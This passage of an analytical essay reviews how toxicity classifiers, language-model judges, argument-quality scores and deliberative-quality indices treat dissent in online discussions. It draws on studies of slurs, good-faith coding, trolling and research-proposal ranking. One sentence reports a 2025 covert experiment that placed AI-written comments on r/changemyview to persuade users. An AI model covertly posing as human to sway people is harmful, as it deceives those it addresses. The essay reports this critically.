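*From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News* (Hede, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) found that Perspective was inadequate for measuring incivility in news, partly because it associated words for social groups with incivility. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that they also relied heavily on such words. The services tended to flag neutral descriptions that mentioned Black people, Jews, gay people or Muslims, as well as dialects and counter-speech (replies that oppose hateful posts). They also missed hateful posts that used coded language and named no group. A person who objects to how a forum treats Muslims will probably have to use the word "Muslims", so such a filter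 is more likely to delete the objection than a carefully worded post that is hostile to Muslims.

Perspective API's last day will be 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, call it the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement in several research fields. Language models are taking over this work, and in principle they can use context that older classifiers ignored.

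So far the evidence that they use it well is poor. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language-model systems on 300 social media posts containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities concerned had judged whether each post used the slur derogatorily or reclaimed it to express pride or belonging. The systems' agreement with the majority judgment ranged from a kappa of −0.10 to 0.30. It was worst on the slur that Black communities have reclaimed, where almost every system did worse than chance. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right about 59% of the time. Only two systems beat that, and only when the prompt included definitions.

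There are reasons not to read too much into the exact numbers. The systems are mostly from 2024, including GPT-4o. One of them, which flagged every reclaimed post, was designed to screen requests to chatbots. The human judges answered assuming that the author belonged to the group, which a filter can't determine from a single post. This limits all such filters, because the same sentence can be friendly or hateful depending on who wrote it.

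A less obvious bias is against comments that say "you", as almost anybody who argues does. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small current model from Anthropic, flagged as toxic 12% of the non-toxic comments that didn't contain "you" or a related word, and 51% of those that contained four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

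People tend to address the person they disagree with, and they do so more as an exchange goes on. With each level of reply, toxicity falls by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rises by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. A moderator who relied on Haiku would conclude that arguments get nastier as they continue and might start closing them early. Showing Haiku the comment that each reply was answering made the false rise larger.

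Some of Haiku's supposed errors look like reasonable calls. No rater called the comment "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" toxic. Haiku flagged it, but stopped when "you" became "they", and insulting someone to their face is arguably worse than doing so in the third person. But that can't explain Haiku's call on the awesome article. Raters who saw the preceding comments, and so knew who was being addressed, didn't find that toxicity rose with depth either.

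Kappa doesn't reveal this kind of bias. In an example from Yue and Vance, 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6. A program finds 80% of the toxic comments. It also wrongly flags 5% of the non-toxic comments at the start of a thread, and one percentage point more at each level of reply. Its kappa is 0.58, which is respectable for this kind of work, yet the share of comments it flags rises by 0.9 points per level while the true share of toxic comments stays the same. Yue and Vance propose having people label a well-chosen sample and using those labels to correct the program's result. A thousand human labels were enough to rule out Haiku's finding.

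### Judging a comment by what happens next

Another approach looks at what a comment leads to rather than how it sounds. In *I Beg to Differ*, De Kock and Vlachos (2021) collected 7,425 disputes from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and 201 more that the editors had escalated to a volunteer mediator. They treated escalation as a sign that the discussion hadn't been constructive, and trained models to predict it from the text.

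Toxicity scores did little better than random guessing at this. De Kock and Vlachos scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect model. Random guessing scored 0.121, toxicity 0.140, politeness markers 0.232, and the best model, which took account of the order and structure of the messages, 0.400. De Kock and Vlachos suggest that some comments that look toxic out of context are spirited discussion. For example, editors sometimes challenge each other's credentials, which would be rude in casual conversation but can help settle a dispute about facts.

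Escalation to mediation is a rough proxy. Editors who don't escalate a dispute may have resolved it, given up, or never heard of mediation. A dissenter who is right may need a mediator because everyone else on the page is wrong. When De Kock and Vlachos judged 35 disputes by hand, their verdicts matched the escalation labels in 25.

In *Identifying Constructive Conflict in Online Discussions through Controversial yet Toxicity Resilient Posts* (2025; ICWSM conference, May 2026), Seckin, Truong and colleagues look for posts that people disagree about without becoming abusive. One of their two scores, controversiality, is the likelihood that people would argue about a post. They trained the model for this score on about 3,500 Wikipedia topics, each rated by at least ten people, with "snow leopard" at the low end and "feminism" at the high end.

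The other score is toxicity resilience, which depends on the replies to a post. If a post has *n* direct replies in the sample and *t*ᵢ is the toxicity of reply *i*, its toxicity attraction is

*A* = (*t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ) / *n*

A post with a low *A* is resilient. Seckin and colleagues calculated *A* for 1.4 million Reddit posts, from five to ten replies to each, and trained a model to predict *A* from the post alone. A post shows constructive conflict if it's more controversial than the median post and attracts less toxicity.

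Resilience was quite different from politeness. About 8% of the posts were toxic, while 53% drew at least one toxic reply. Only 6% were toxic and also drew a toxic reply, so nearly nine out of ten posts that drew one weren't toxic themselves. The average toxicity of a post's replies had a rank correlation of 0.26 with the post's own toxicity and 0.70 with the trained model's predictions.

A platform that promoted posts only for their low toxicity would fill up with bland ones. Requiring posts to be controversial as well prevents this. Student loan forgiveness, climate change and healthcare policy each had some posts that were both controversial and resilient.

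But resilience closely resembles the count of heated replies that led the imaginary forum's program to delete objections, because it rates the author by other people's behavior. Abortion and LGBTQ+ rights were among the topics that attracted the most toxicity, so a dissenter on those topics starts at a disadvantage.

One of the paper's examples is a post asking whether everyone could just move somewhere colder if the world gets too hot. It was more controversial than about 81% of posts and attracted less toxicity than about 94%, so by these measures it is a model of constructive conflict. Another example, an angry post arguing that universal healthcare would help small businesses, was at the 75th percentile for attracting toxicity. The second post has a much better claim to be a contribution, whether or not one agrees with its conclusion.

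Seckin and colleagues also found that controversial posts with more questions, hedging and thanks drew less toxic replies, and suggest that platforms could prompt people to write this way. Questions had by far the strongest association, with a correlation of −0.44. "Name-calling" was associated with more toxic replies (0.36), but they measured it by the share of proper nouns in a post, so an objection that named the manager who had ignored the test data would count. The correlations are also across different posts, mostly by different people, so they don't show that rewording a particular post would have made the replies less toxic.

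The way Seckin and colleagues measured the replies also has problems. They excluded comments that moderators had deleted, which were probably some of the most toxic, and scored the rest with an OpenAI moderation model. Chance and Chang found that this model, among others, gave high hate and harassment scores to reclaimed language. A post that starts a friendly conversation among people who use such language could therefore appear to have attracted abuse.

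### Good faith in a single reply

Unlike tone and consequences, intent isn't observable. A program that could detect it would be very valuable, since it could in principle keep a rude warning given in good faith and remove courteous questions asked in bad faith. *In Bad Faith* (Chen, Leitch and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build one for replies on X, formerly Twitter.

One study collected replies to 601 posts that large US news organisations and government agencies made in 2024. Each post had at least 100 comments. Two coders labelled a random sample of 400 replies as good or bad faith, and a third resolved disagreements. Dropping three replies that weren't in English left 397. The first two coders agreed 87.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.64. The researchers then gave ChatGPT-4 the codebook, the original post and the reply, and asked it to answer in one word whether the reply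 was in good faith.

| | People: good faith | People: bad faith | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT: good faith | 103 | 19 | 122 |
| ChatGPT: bad faith | 23 | 252 | 275 |
| Total | 126 | 271 | 397 |

ChatGPT matched the human labels on 355 of the 397 replies, or 89%, for a kappa of 0.75. Chen and colleagues conclude that it performs about as well as a human coder. But the two kappas aren't quite comparable, because one measures agreement between two individuals and the other measures ChatGPT's agreement with labels that had already been through a tie-break. A fairer test would compare each coder with labels decided by other people.

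ChatGPT labelled 23 of the 126 good-faith replies (18%) as bad faith. It was right about 92% of the replies it called bad faith, but that's partly because bad faith was so common in the sample. If a company used the same program on 1,000 internal comments, of which 100 were in bad faith, and the error rates stayed the same, it would flag 93 of the bad-faith comments and about 164 of the good-faith ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged comments would be in good faith.

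Chen and colleagues also used ChatGPT to classify all 31,283 distinct replies, and it classified 75.1% as bad faith. For replies from verified accounts, which X tends to rank higher, the paper's abstract gives a bad-faith rate of 91.7%, but its results section gives 81.3%, compared with 71.5% for unverified accounts. The 81.3% figure is more believable, since the human coders put the rate for verified accounts at 78.1%.

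A bigger concern is that these percentages rest on signs that have little to do with whether the writer is concealing an aim or would respond to reasons. The codebook's signs of bad faith include a sarcastic, dismissive, aggressive or derogatory tone, personal attacks, broad unsupported statements and simple solutions to complex problems. Its signs of good faith include a respectful or playful tone. A furious but sincere person can easily meet the criteria for bad faith. The rude warning meets at least two of them, although it also contains the sort of evidence that counts towards good faith under the codebook.

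Chen and colleagues' examples have the same difficulty. One bad-faith reply mocks the age of two NASA astronauts. It's unkind and adds nothing, but there's no particular reason to think the writer was insincere. One good-faith reply, to a post criticising NBC News for hiring someone, says that person "belongs in jail". It isn't obviously gentler than some of the bad-faith replies, but it agrees with the post, and agreement may make a reply seem more sincere. The published figures don't show whether it does, or how many of the 271 bad-faith replies were merely rude.

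Even with a codebook that didn't mention tone, coders would struggle to judge single replies. They can tell whether someone is willing to respond to reasons only after somebody has offered that person some, and the coders saw only one post and one reply.

Wikipedia's approach is better in one respect, because it has used separate classifiers to predict whether an edit does damage and whether the editor meant well. They can identify a damaging edit that was probably made in good faith, such as a newcomer breaking a table while trying to correct it, and a patroller can then explain the mistake instead of issuing a warning for vandalism. The classifiers can also use facts beyond the wording, such as how long the editor has had an account. That helps on average, but it could count against a newcomer with a good objection. Volunteers supplied the labels for both classifiers, so the second one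 predicts volunteers' guesses about intent, which may be wrong.

### Defining trolling by motive

Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026), in *@GROKSET*, come closer to a definition based on intent. They collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations on X involving Grok, the platform's built-in language model, and used one of Google's Gemini models to look for trolling. In their prompt, they told the model that trolls cause conflict for amusement, while people in a heated argument may insult each other but are trying to prove a point. They added that a single insult or challenging question isn't enough to count as trolling.

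That's a sensible definition, and the insult to the thermostat team would meet it while the rude warning wouldn't. But the same prompt then instructs the model to follow a decision rule exactly, answering yes if the conversation contains sarcasm, bad-faith questions or clear misinformation, or is intended to provoke or annoy. Under this rule, a sarcastic engineer with a serious objection counts as a troll, and so does someone who sincerely repeats a false claim. Because the definition and the rule conflict, the model's labels could reflect either.

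Migliarini and colleagues' main example of adversarial provocation is unconvincing. One user joked that they would like to see an AI go on a three-day bender, and another asked Grok whether AI can drink, which looks like two people having a bit of fun. Three annotators reviewed all 366 of Grok's replies that a toxicity classifier had flagged, but the paper reports no such check on the trolling labels, so there is no kappa to show whether people would agree with them.

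### Polite questions without end

Migliarini and colleagues' list of trolling types includes sealioning, but their prompt exempts persistent questions from someone who really wants to understand or to challenge a point. This distinction is right, but the model has to draw it from the conversation alone.

A sealion would score well on most of the measures above. The courteous questioner on the thermostat team avoids insults, asks questions and thanks people, all of which are associated with less toxic replies on Reddit. Chen and colleagues' codebook counts a respectful tone, constructive inquiry and encouraging further interaction as signs of good faith. Haiku might rate the questioner's messages less favorably because they use the word "you", but that would be the wrong reason.

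A better model can't fully solve the problem of judging intent from text. Suppose 100 people send a team the same three polite questions, and 20 of them only want to waste its time. A program that sees only the words has to give all 100 people the same score. It can flag everyone and be wrong about 80 people, or flag nobody and miss 20. At best, it can correctly estimate that each person has a 20% chance of acting in bad faith.

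In one conversation in the Grok data, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-containing preservative used in some vaccines, then whether people have methylmercury in their bodies, and then whether the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is a reliable source. Either a worried parent or someone trying to convince an audience that vaccines are poisonous could ask these questions in this order. Migliarini and colleagues include the conversation as an example of discussion about vaccine safety and don't call it trolling.

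More context helps. If earlier messages show that the thermostat team has already answered the same question twice, asking it again is more likely to be sealioning. But people also repeat questions because the answers were evasive, and a team that has been hiding a fault will probably say it has already dealt with the matter. To tell these cases apart, a program would have to assess whether the earlier answers were good, which requires scoring reasons as well as tone.

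The team could also ask the questioner what answer would satisfy them, and then provide it. An honest sceptic can usually name something, such as the test log, and will have something new to say after reading it. If the questioner ignores the log and moves on to another definition, that is better evidence of bad faith than any single message. It isn't conclusive either, since some honest people are bad at explaining what they want and a patient sealion can learn to give the expected responses. But the team can protect its time without settling the motive. It can link to the earlier answer once and stop replying until the questioner raises something new, which is only a small burden on an honest person.

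## Scoring the quality of the argument

Many researchers define a good argument using a taxonomy that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) briefly defines the taxonomy's three main dimensions. An argument is *cogent* if its premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and together sufficient to support it. It is *effective* if it persuades its audience. It is *reasonable* if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes dealing with counterarguments.

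Take the polite objection to the thermostat launch, which used figures on support staff and customer requests to argue for a month's delay. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), a judge might score it like this:

| Dimension | Score | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cogency | 2 | The figures are relevant and easy to check, but nothing shows that a month's wait would help |
| Effectiveness | 3 | The message is clear, friendly and concrete |
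| Reasonableness | 2 | It raises a problem the team has to deal with, but ignores the cost of delay |

Another judge could reasonably disagree with any of these scores. The rude warning about overheating would probably get 3 for cogency and 1 for effectiveness. Scoring the two separately lets a judge give credit for the data and still record the insult, whereas a toxicity score would measure only the insult.

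Effectiveness and reasonableness both depend on the audience, though. If most of the team badly wants to launch, hardly any objection will persuade them or seem acceptable. Dissent therefore starts at a disadvantage on two of the three dimensions, and a single overall score would reflect it.

### Ratings and comparisons

The simplest way to score arguments is to have judges rate each one on a fixed scale. In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three experts rated arguments from 1 to 3 on 15 dimensions (the three above, eleven narrower ones such as clarity and emotional appeal, and overall quality). *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) applied the same taxonomy to 5,285 arguments from real-world writing. But judges use scales differently. If one judge gives most arguments a 3 and another gives most a 2, an objection's score depends partly on which judge rated it.

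Judges can instead look at two arguments at a time and pick the better one. A statistical model, usually the Bradley-Terry model, then turns these choices into a ranking. It gives each argument *i* a positive strength γᵢ and assumes that

P(*i* beats *j*) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

Suppose 15 judges compare three objections to the launch, one about overheating, one about support staff and one about ugly packaging:

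| Comparison | Result | Share won by the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overheating against support | 10–5 | 2/3 |
| Support against packaging | 10–5 | 2/3 |
| Overheating against packaging | 12–3 | 4/5 |

Strengths of 4 for overheating, 2 for support and 1 for packaging fit these results exactly, since 4/(4 + 2) = 2/3, 2/(2 + 1) = 2/3 and 4/(4 + 1) = 4/5. Only the ratios matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would fit equally well. Real results rarely fit exactly, so a program searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable.

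The model can hide real disagreement. Suppose judges prefer the overheating objection to the support objection 10–5, support to packaging 10–5, and packaging to overheating 10–5. Each objection wins 15 of its 30 comparisons, so the model gives all three the same strength and predicts even odds for every pair, even though the judges favored one side two to one in each.

A bigger limitation for judging dissent is that the strengths are only relative. The best of three bad objections ranks first, and the ranking doesn't show whether it's good enough to delay a launch. Absolute ratings are worse for ordering arguments, but they let raters mark every argument as poor.

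### How closely language models match people

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested 12 freely downloadable models on 1,271 arguments about 20 debate topics. Crowd workers had already made 13,952 comparisons between the arguments. The best model, Llama-70B, agreed with the crowd's choices at a kappa of 0.493. Bradley-Terry rankings based on model choices correlated with the human rankings at 0.327 to 0.477, depending on the correlation measure.

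The models were much more consistent with themselves, changing their answer across three runs in fewer than 7.75% of cases. This makes them fairly reliable, even where it's doubtful that their answers were valid. It's hard to say how good a kappa of 0.493 is, because only one crowd worker judged each pair and nobody knows how often a second would have agreed. The models also came from older families such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, and current ones may well do better.

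*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) contains 951 critiques of short texts. Most concern questions that nobody can settle by looking up the answer, such as whether a moral theory is right. Experts, rather than a crowd, scored each critique from 0 to 1 on several scales. *Centrality* is how much the point under attack matters to the text, and *strength* is how successfully the critique attacks that point. Other scales include correctness, clarity and *dead weight*, the share of the critique that has nothing to do with criticising the text.

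Separating centrality from strength is useful because a correct objection can still be minor. One text praised approval voting, in which people may vote for as many candidates as they like, and listed several advantages. A critique showed that voters might still have to think strategically. All four raters gave it at least 0.94 for clarity and 0.96 for correctness, but their overall scores were around 0.3:

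| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Centrality × strength | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

The raters differed a lot on strength but much less on the overall score. One rater can reasonably describe a critique as a strong attack on a small point while another describes it as a weak attack on a larger one, so Cooper and colleagues recommend using only the product of the attack's strength and the point's size.

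Rating a short text and critique this way took about 5 to 15 minutes, which would be impractical for a busy forum. The rater also has to know the rest of the discussion. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone who objects that utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should maximise total wellbeing, has trouble with infinite amounts of it. That's a sensible objection, but it's nearly irrelevant if the utilitarian has already said that the theory only covers finite cases.

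One example shows how a language model can overrate an objection that merely sounds right. Philosophers often hold that facts alone can't establish what anyone ought to do. The example text is meant to refute this with the following argument: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. A critique of the text objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection is clear but wrong, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three experts gave the critique full marks for clarity and 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, gave it 0.9 for strength and called the supposed mistake a well-known fallacy.

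The experts gave 1.0 to another critique, which found the real problem in the second premise. Saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, already implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The two critiques open with almost the same words, so a judge has to follow the logic to tell them apart.

Opus 4 is now well out of date. Cooper and colleagues also deliberately added critiques that the best LLM judges disagreed on, so the dataset is harder to judge than ordinary discussion. They found that more capable models generally did better, but that reasoning before answering usually didn't help.

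### Choosing between research proposals

A research proposal is also an argument that a project is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged each proposal independently, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

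Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals matched other researchers' preferences only 53% of the time, which is about chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for preferences the researcher felt strongly confident about, but stayed around chance for less confident ones. Baig and colleagues built the final test from 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

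On those 92 pairs, human researchers match the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

The 60% is weaker evidence of ability than it looks. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. If all 19 models that Baig and colleagues tested had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would have been roughly 40%. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Both results suggest some real skill, but the 69% also implies that Fable 5 got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right.

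The human figure comes from favorable conditions. A reader pointed out in the online discussion of *TASTE* that the researchers could talk to each other and the models couldn't. One of the researchers behind the test accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals, and added that a model with enough reasoning time should not need to imitate that discussion.

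In *AI #195* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi described later TASTE results in which removing a shortcut made scores decline over time, especially for OpenAI's models, which fell below chance. Zvi suggested that the models may have a different research philosophy, in which case the "right" answers are partly a matter of opinion.

A model that chose at random would score about 50%, so one that reliably scores well below that must be detecting something the researchers care about and choosing the opposite. With 92 pairs, though, a score slightly below 50% could be luck. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) uses 80 comparisons to separate models that consistently disagree with the human authors' choice of direction from models whose choices are unstable. It doesn't assume that the authors chose correctly.

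TASTE has to treat the researchers' preferences as correct, so a model loses points whenever it disagrees with them, even if the model is right. This is a serious problem for anyone using such a test to choose a judge of dissent. Baig and colleagues studied transcripts of the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal. They attributed another 23% to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Discussion can correct a misreading, but people often dissent only because they have different expectations about what will work.

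### What misleads the judge

When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of two proposals, some models changed the probability they gave to their preferred one by as much as 25 percentage points. Averaging over both orders removes the direct effect, but the models most sensitive to order still tended to do worse.

Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. This drove 42% of their justifications when both proposals answered the same question, compared with 5% when the questions differed. Hiding the question improved accuracy by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs concerned. A judge with this habit would be bad for dissent, because some of the most useful objections are that the group is asking the wrong question. For example, if the thermostat team asks which day of the week is best for the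 launch, the judge might give "the units overheat" a low score for not answering the question, even though it is an excellent contribution.

Length can also mislead a judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) padded answers by rewording points the answers had already made. Some models usually preferred the padded version, though GPT-4 rarely did. Tests of judges can miss this fault. Cooper and colleagues warn that almost all the long critiques they wrote themselves were strong, so a judge could do well on their data just by rewarding length or their writing style.

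Fluency is becoming a worse guide to the quality of an argument because language models can produce it so easily. *IdeaTaste* (2026) reports a blinded review in which experts compared model-written research proposals with human-written papers published in 2026. The proposals came closest to the papers on presentation and fell furthest behind on expected success. A judge that gives much weight to polish is therefore relying on the quality that differed least between the two groups.

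Confident wording probably has a similar effect, because clarity and the author's credibility both count towards effectiveness. "I may have misread the log, but nine units seem to have overheated" sounds less clear and less credible than a flat assertion, so an honest objector could lose points for admitting uncertainty.

Judges also find it hard to set their own opinions aside, since cogency depends on whether the premises are worth believing. A judge who is sure that the thermostats are safe will struggle to accept a premise that they aren't. Cooper and colleagues suggest that safety training may make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, and that training them to please users may harm their judgment in other ways. Researchers can test for this bias by writing equally good arguments for both sides of a question and seeing whether the judge scores one side higher on average.

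### Counting changed minds

Persuasion is an alternative measure that avoids some of these problems. On Reddit's r/changemyview, people post an opinion they hold and invite others to argue against it. Users whose view changes, even partly, can award a "delta" to the comment that changed it, and they must explain what changed.

The person who awards a delta started out disagreeing, so the award can't simply reward a comment for matching their original opinion. Their explanation also shows which reason changed their mind. This makes a delta much more informative than a "like", and researchers can collect deltas for free.

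But an objection can change minds without being good, because false claims can persuade people too. Suppose someone falsely tells the thermostat team that a competitor has just recalled a similar product. The team might well postpone the launch, and would be worse informed than before. Persuasion measured on r/changemyview can also be manipulated, and in 2025 the forum was the site of a covert experiment with AI-written comments.

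Dissent can also be useful without winning anyone over. In the pilot-selection experiment by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, disagreement helped groups even when every member began with a wrong choice, so the benefit didn't come from members persuading others to accept their initial choice. Mill's third reason for tolerating objections also applies, since people who answer a mistaken objection may understand their own view better and hold it just as firmly.

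Whether a comment earns a delta depends on the audience as well as the argument. People who post on r/changemyview have volunteered to have their views challenged, so an objection that earns several deltas there could fail to persuade a manager who has promised investors a launch date. Even with a willing audience, the delta may go to the comment that finally changes someone's mind when earlier comments did most of the persuading.

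When an argument changes someone's mind, that is better evidence of its quality if the person can check the claim. If the test engineer reads the overheating data and stops supporting the launch, that should count for more than a similar change by someone who hasn't seen the data.

### Warnings without reasons

Some good objections contain almost no argument, because people often have tacit knowledge, which they can use but can't easily put into words. Suppose a technician who has assembled thermostats for 20 years writes, "Don't ship these. The relay sounds wrong." The technician is right about the relay, which is the switch that turns the heating on and off.

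The product manager replies, "All nine overheated units came from the first batch, and the supplier has since replaced the faulty part. Later units have passed every test. If we wait, we'll miss the winter season without making anyone safer." In fact, the supplier hasn't replaced the part.

| | Technician's warning | Manager's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cogency | 1 | 3 |
| Effectiveness | 1 | 3 |
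| Reasonableness | 1 | 3 |
| Is the main claim true? | Yes | No |

A judge who gave these scores from the text alone may have applied the definitions correctly. A premise is acceptable if it's rational to believe it, and a judge who hasn't contacted the supplier may rationally believe the manager. "The relay sounds wrong" gives the judge very little to assess.

The technician's experience is a good reason to take the warning seriously, but the taxonomy counts an author's credibility as part of effectiveness, not cogency. A judge who scores only cogency, to protect dissenters from a hostile audience, will therefore ignore the best evidence in the technician's favor.

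The team can often fix this problem by asking for reasons, although it seems like a strong objection to scoring arguments at all. If somebody asks what is wrong with the sound, the technician might say that the relay clicks twice when it closes, and that relays that did this in an earlier model got stuck and left the heating on. The team can check both claims, and the warning now deserves a much higher score for cogency. A moderation program could post this question automatically whenever a short objection would otherwise get a low score.

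There's some evidence that software can help people express themselves during an argument. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an assistant built on GPT-3 suggested rewordings to people discussing gun control one-on-one. The suggestions improved the quality of the conversations and made people feel better understood. A question would be more useful to the technician than a better-worded message, though. An assistant that supplied plausible reasons of its own would make things worse, because the team would be assessing reasons the technician never had.

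Asking for reasons won't always work. Some people can hear that a relay is faulty without being able to say how, and may invent a bad reason when pressed. A judge who marked down the warning because of that reason would be discounting a valid warning. In that case, the team could have the technician pick out the suspicious units by ear and run them overnight. The questions also need a limit, because a manager who wants to launch could keep demanding reasons until the technician gives up.

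Questions help less with the manager's reply. A person who argues well for a false claim can answer each question with another plausible detail, and a judge who sees only the text may raise the score every time, so somebody has to check the claim with the supplier.

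## Scoring the whole discussion

The technician's warning about the relay became convincing only after somebody asked what was wrong with the sound. Scoring each message separately would give credit to the answer but not to the question that prompted it. Political scientists have instead tried to score whole discussions by their deliberative quality, meaning how well the discussions meet standards such as giving reasons, showing respect and answering counterarguments. They developed these measures for parliaments and citizens' assemblies, and researchers now also use them on text chats and conversations between language models.

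### Coding speeches by hand

A widely used measure is the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which Marco Steenbergen and colleagues published in 2003. It builds on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that people should settle political questions by exchanging reasons that everyone affected could accept. Coders score one speech at a time, and only speeches that contain a "demand", a proposal about what the group should or shouldn't do.

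Suppose the polite objector on the thermostat team says this at a meeting: "I'd rather we waited a month. Two people run support, and the last launch brought 900 requests in a week. If that happens again, customers with no heating will wait days for an answer. I know waiting could cost us the start of winter, and that's a real loss. So let's ship to 200 homes now and to everyone else next month." A coder might score the speech like this:

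| Category | Score | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participation | 1 of 1 | Nobody stops the speaker from talking |
| Level of justification | 2 of 3 | One complete reason, clearly linked to the conclusion |
| Content of justification | 2 of 2 | Appeals to customers' welfare, not to one department's interest |
| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 1 of 2 | Nothing negative about customers, but no explicit praise |
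| Respect for other people's demands | 1 of 2 | Doesn't disparage the people who want to launch |
| Respect for counterarguments | 3 of 3 | Mentions the main one and grants that it matters |
| Constructive politics | 2 of 2 | Offers a compromise |

That's 12 points out of 15. A strict coder would skip the rude warning about overheating because it makes no explicit proposal. If the sender added "Call off the launch", the warning would qualify, but it would probably get only 1 point in each of the first four categories and none in the others. The DQI has no category for whether a claim is true, new or important, so the test data would earn a single point, as a reason that the sender hasn't linked to the conclusion.

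Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026) point out in *From DQI to C-DQI* that the index also leaves out clarifying questions and off-topic remarks. The courteous questioner could therefore take up half the meeting without lowering its score, and an honest sceptic who asks for the test log gets no credit.

Interruptions count only if somebody complains about them, and the interrupted speaker then loses the participation point. This makes sense if the aim is to describe a debate, since a debate is bad when people can't finish their sentences. But using the same scores to rank speakers would penalise dissenters for being shouted down.

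There's also no agreed way to combine the seven categories, and researchers have used at least two methods. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) adapted the categories to online chat and added up the scores for each message. Shizgal and colleagues rescaled every category to run from 1 to 4 and took the average.

The choice between raw and stretched scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose two speeches get the same scores on everything except justification and interruption. The first has an excellent justification (3) but is interrupted (0), while the second has a weak justification (1) and is not interrupted (1). If the coder adds up the raw scores, the first speech ranks higher, by 3 points to 2 on these two items. After stretching, the first speech's scores become 4 and 1 and the second's become 2 and 4, so the second ranks higher,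 by 6 to 5.

It is also unclear what counts as a good total. Bächtiger and Lindell write in *“Benchmarking” Deliberative Quality across Sites* that research on deliberation has not produced threshold values for high and low quality. A total of 12 out of 15 can show that one speech did better than another on these categories, but not that the team deliberated well enough to launch a heating device.

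Comparisons between groups are more useful. Li and colleagues randomly assigned 391 three-person groups to prepare in different ways before discussing a US policy. In some groups, each member spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked questions about their own view and how an opponent might reason. These groups scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on the DQI than groups that had watched an irrelevant video, and the benefit was greatest in groups whose members disagreed.

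The same language model, Google's Gemma 4, ran the chatbot and scored the discussions, so the scores may be biased toward habits the chatbot had encouraged. Li and colleagues checked the scores against another model's and against human judgments of 108 messages, which reduces this concern but doesn't remove it.

### Letting software do the coding

AQuA, which Maike Behrendt and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses data to decide how much each category should count. Small trained models score a comment on 20 dimensions, such as whether it gives reasons or uses sarcasm, and AQuA adds up the scores with a fixed weight for each:

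AQuA = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*s*₂₀

Here *s*₁ is the score on the first dimension and *w*₁ is its weight. The weights come from comparing experts' coding with ordinary readers' impressions of how deliberative the comments were. A dimension gets a positive weight if readers tend to find comments with more of it more deliberative, and a negative weight if they tend to find them less so.

A weighted sum lets one quality make up for another. Suppose reasons had a weight of 0.3 and respect a weight of 0.2, with both scored from 0 to 4. A perfectly respectful comment with no reasons would get 0.8, while a disrespectful comment with fairly good reasons (2) would get 0.6. Any fixed weights allow such trades. The weights also depend on readers' impressions, so a prejudice readers share about how a serious person writes becomes part of the score.

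Shizgal and colleagues' computational version, the C-DQI, has language models read a transcript in segments of up to 1,500 words. If *y*ᵢⱼ is the score of segment *i* on category *j*, and the transcript has *n* segments and *m* categories, then

*S*ⱼ = (*y*₁ⱼ + *y*₂ⱼ + … + *y*ₙⱼ) / *n*

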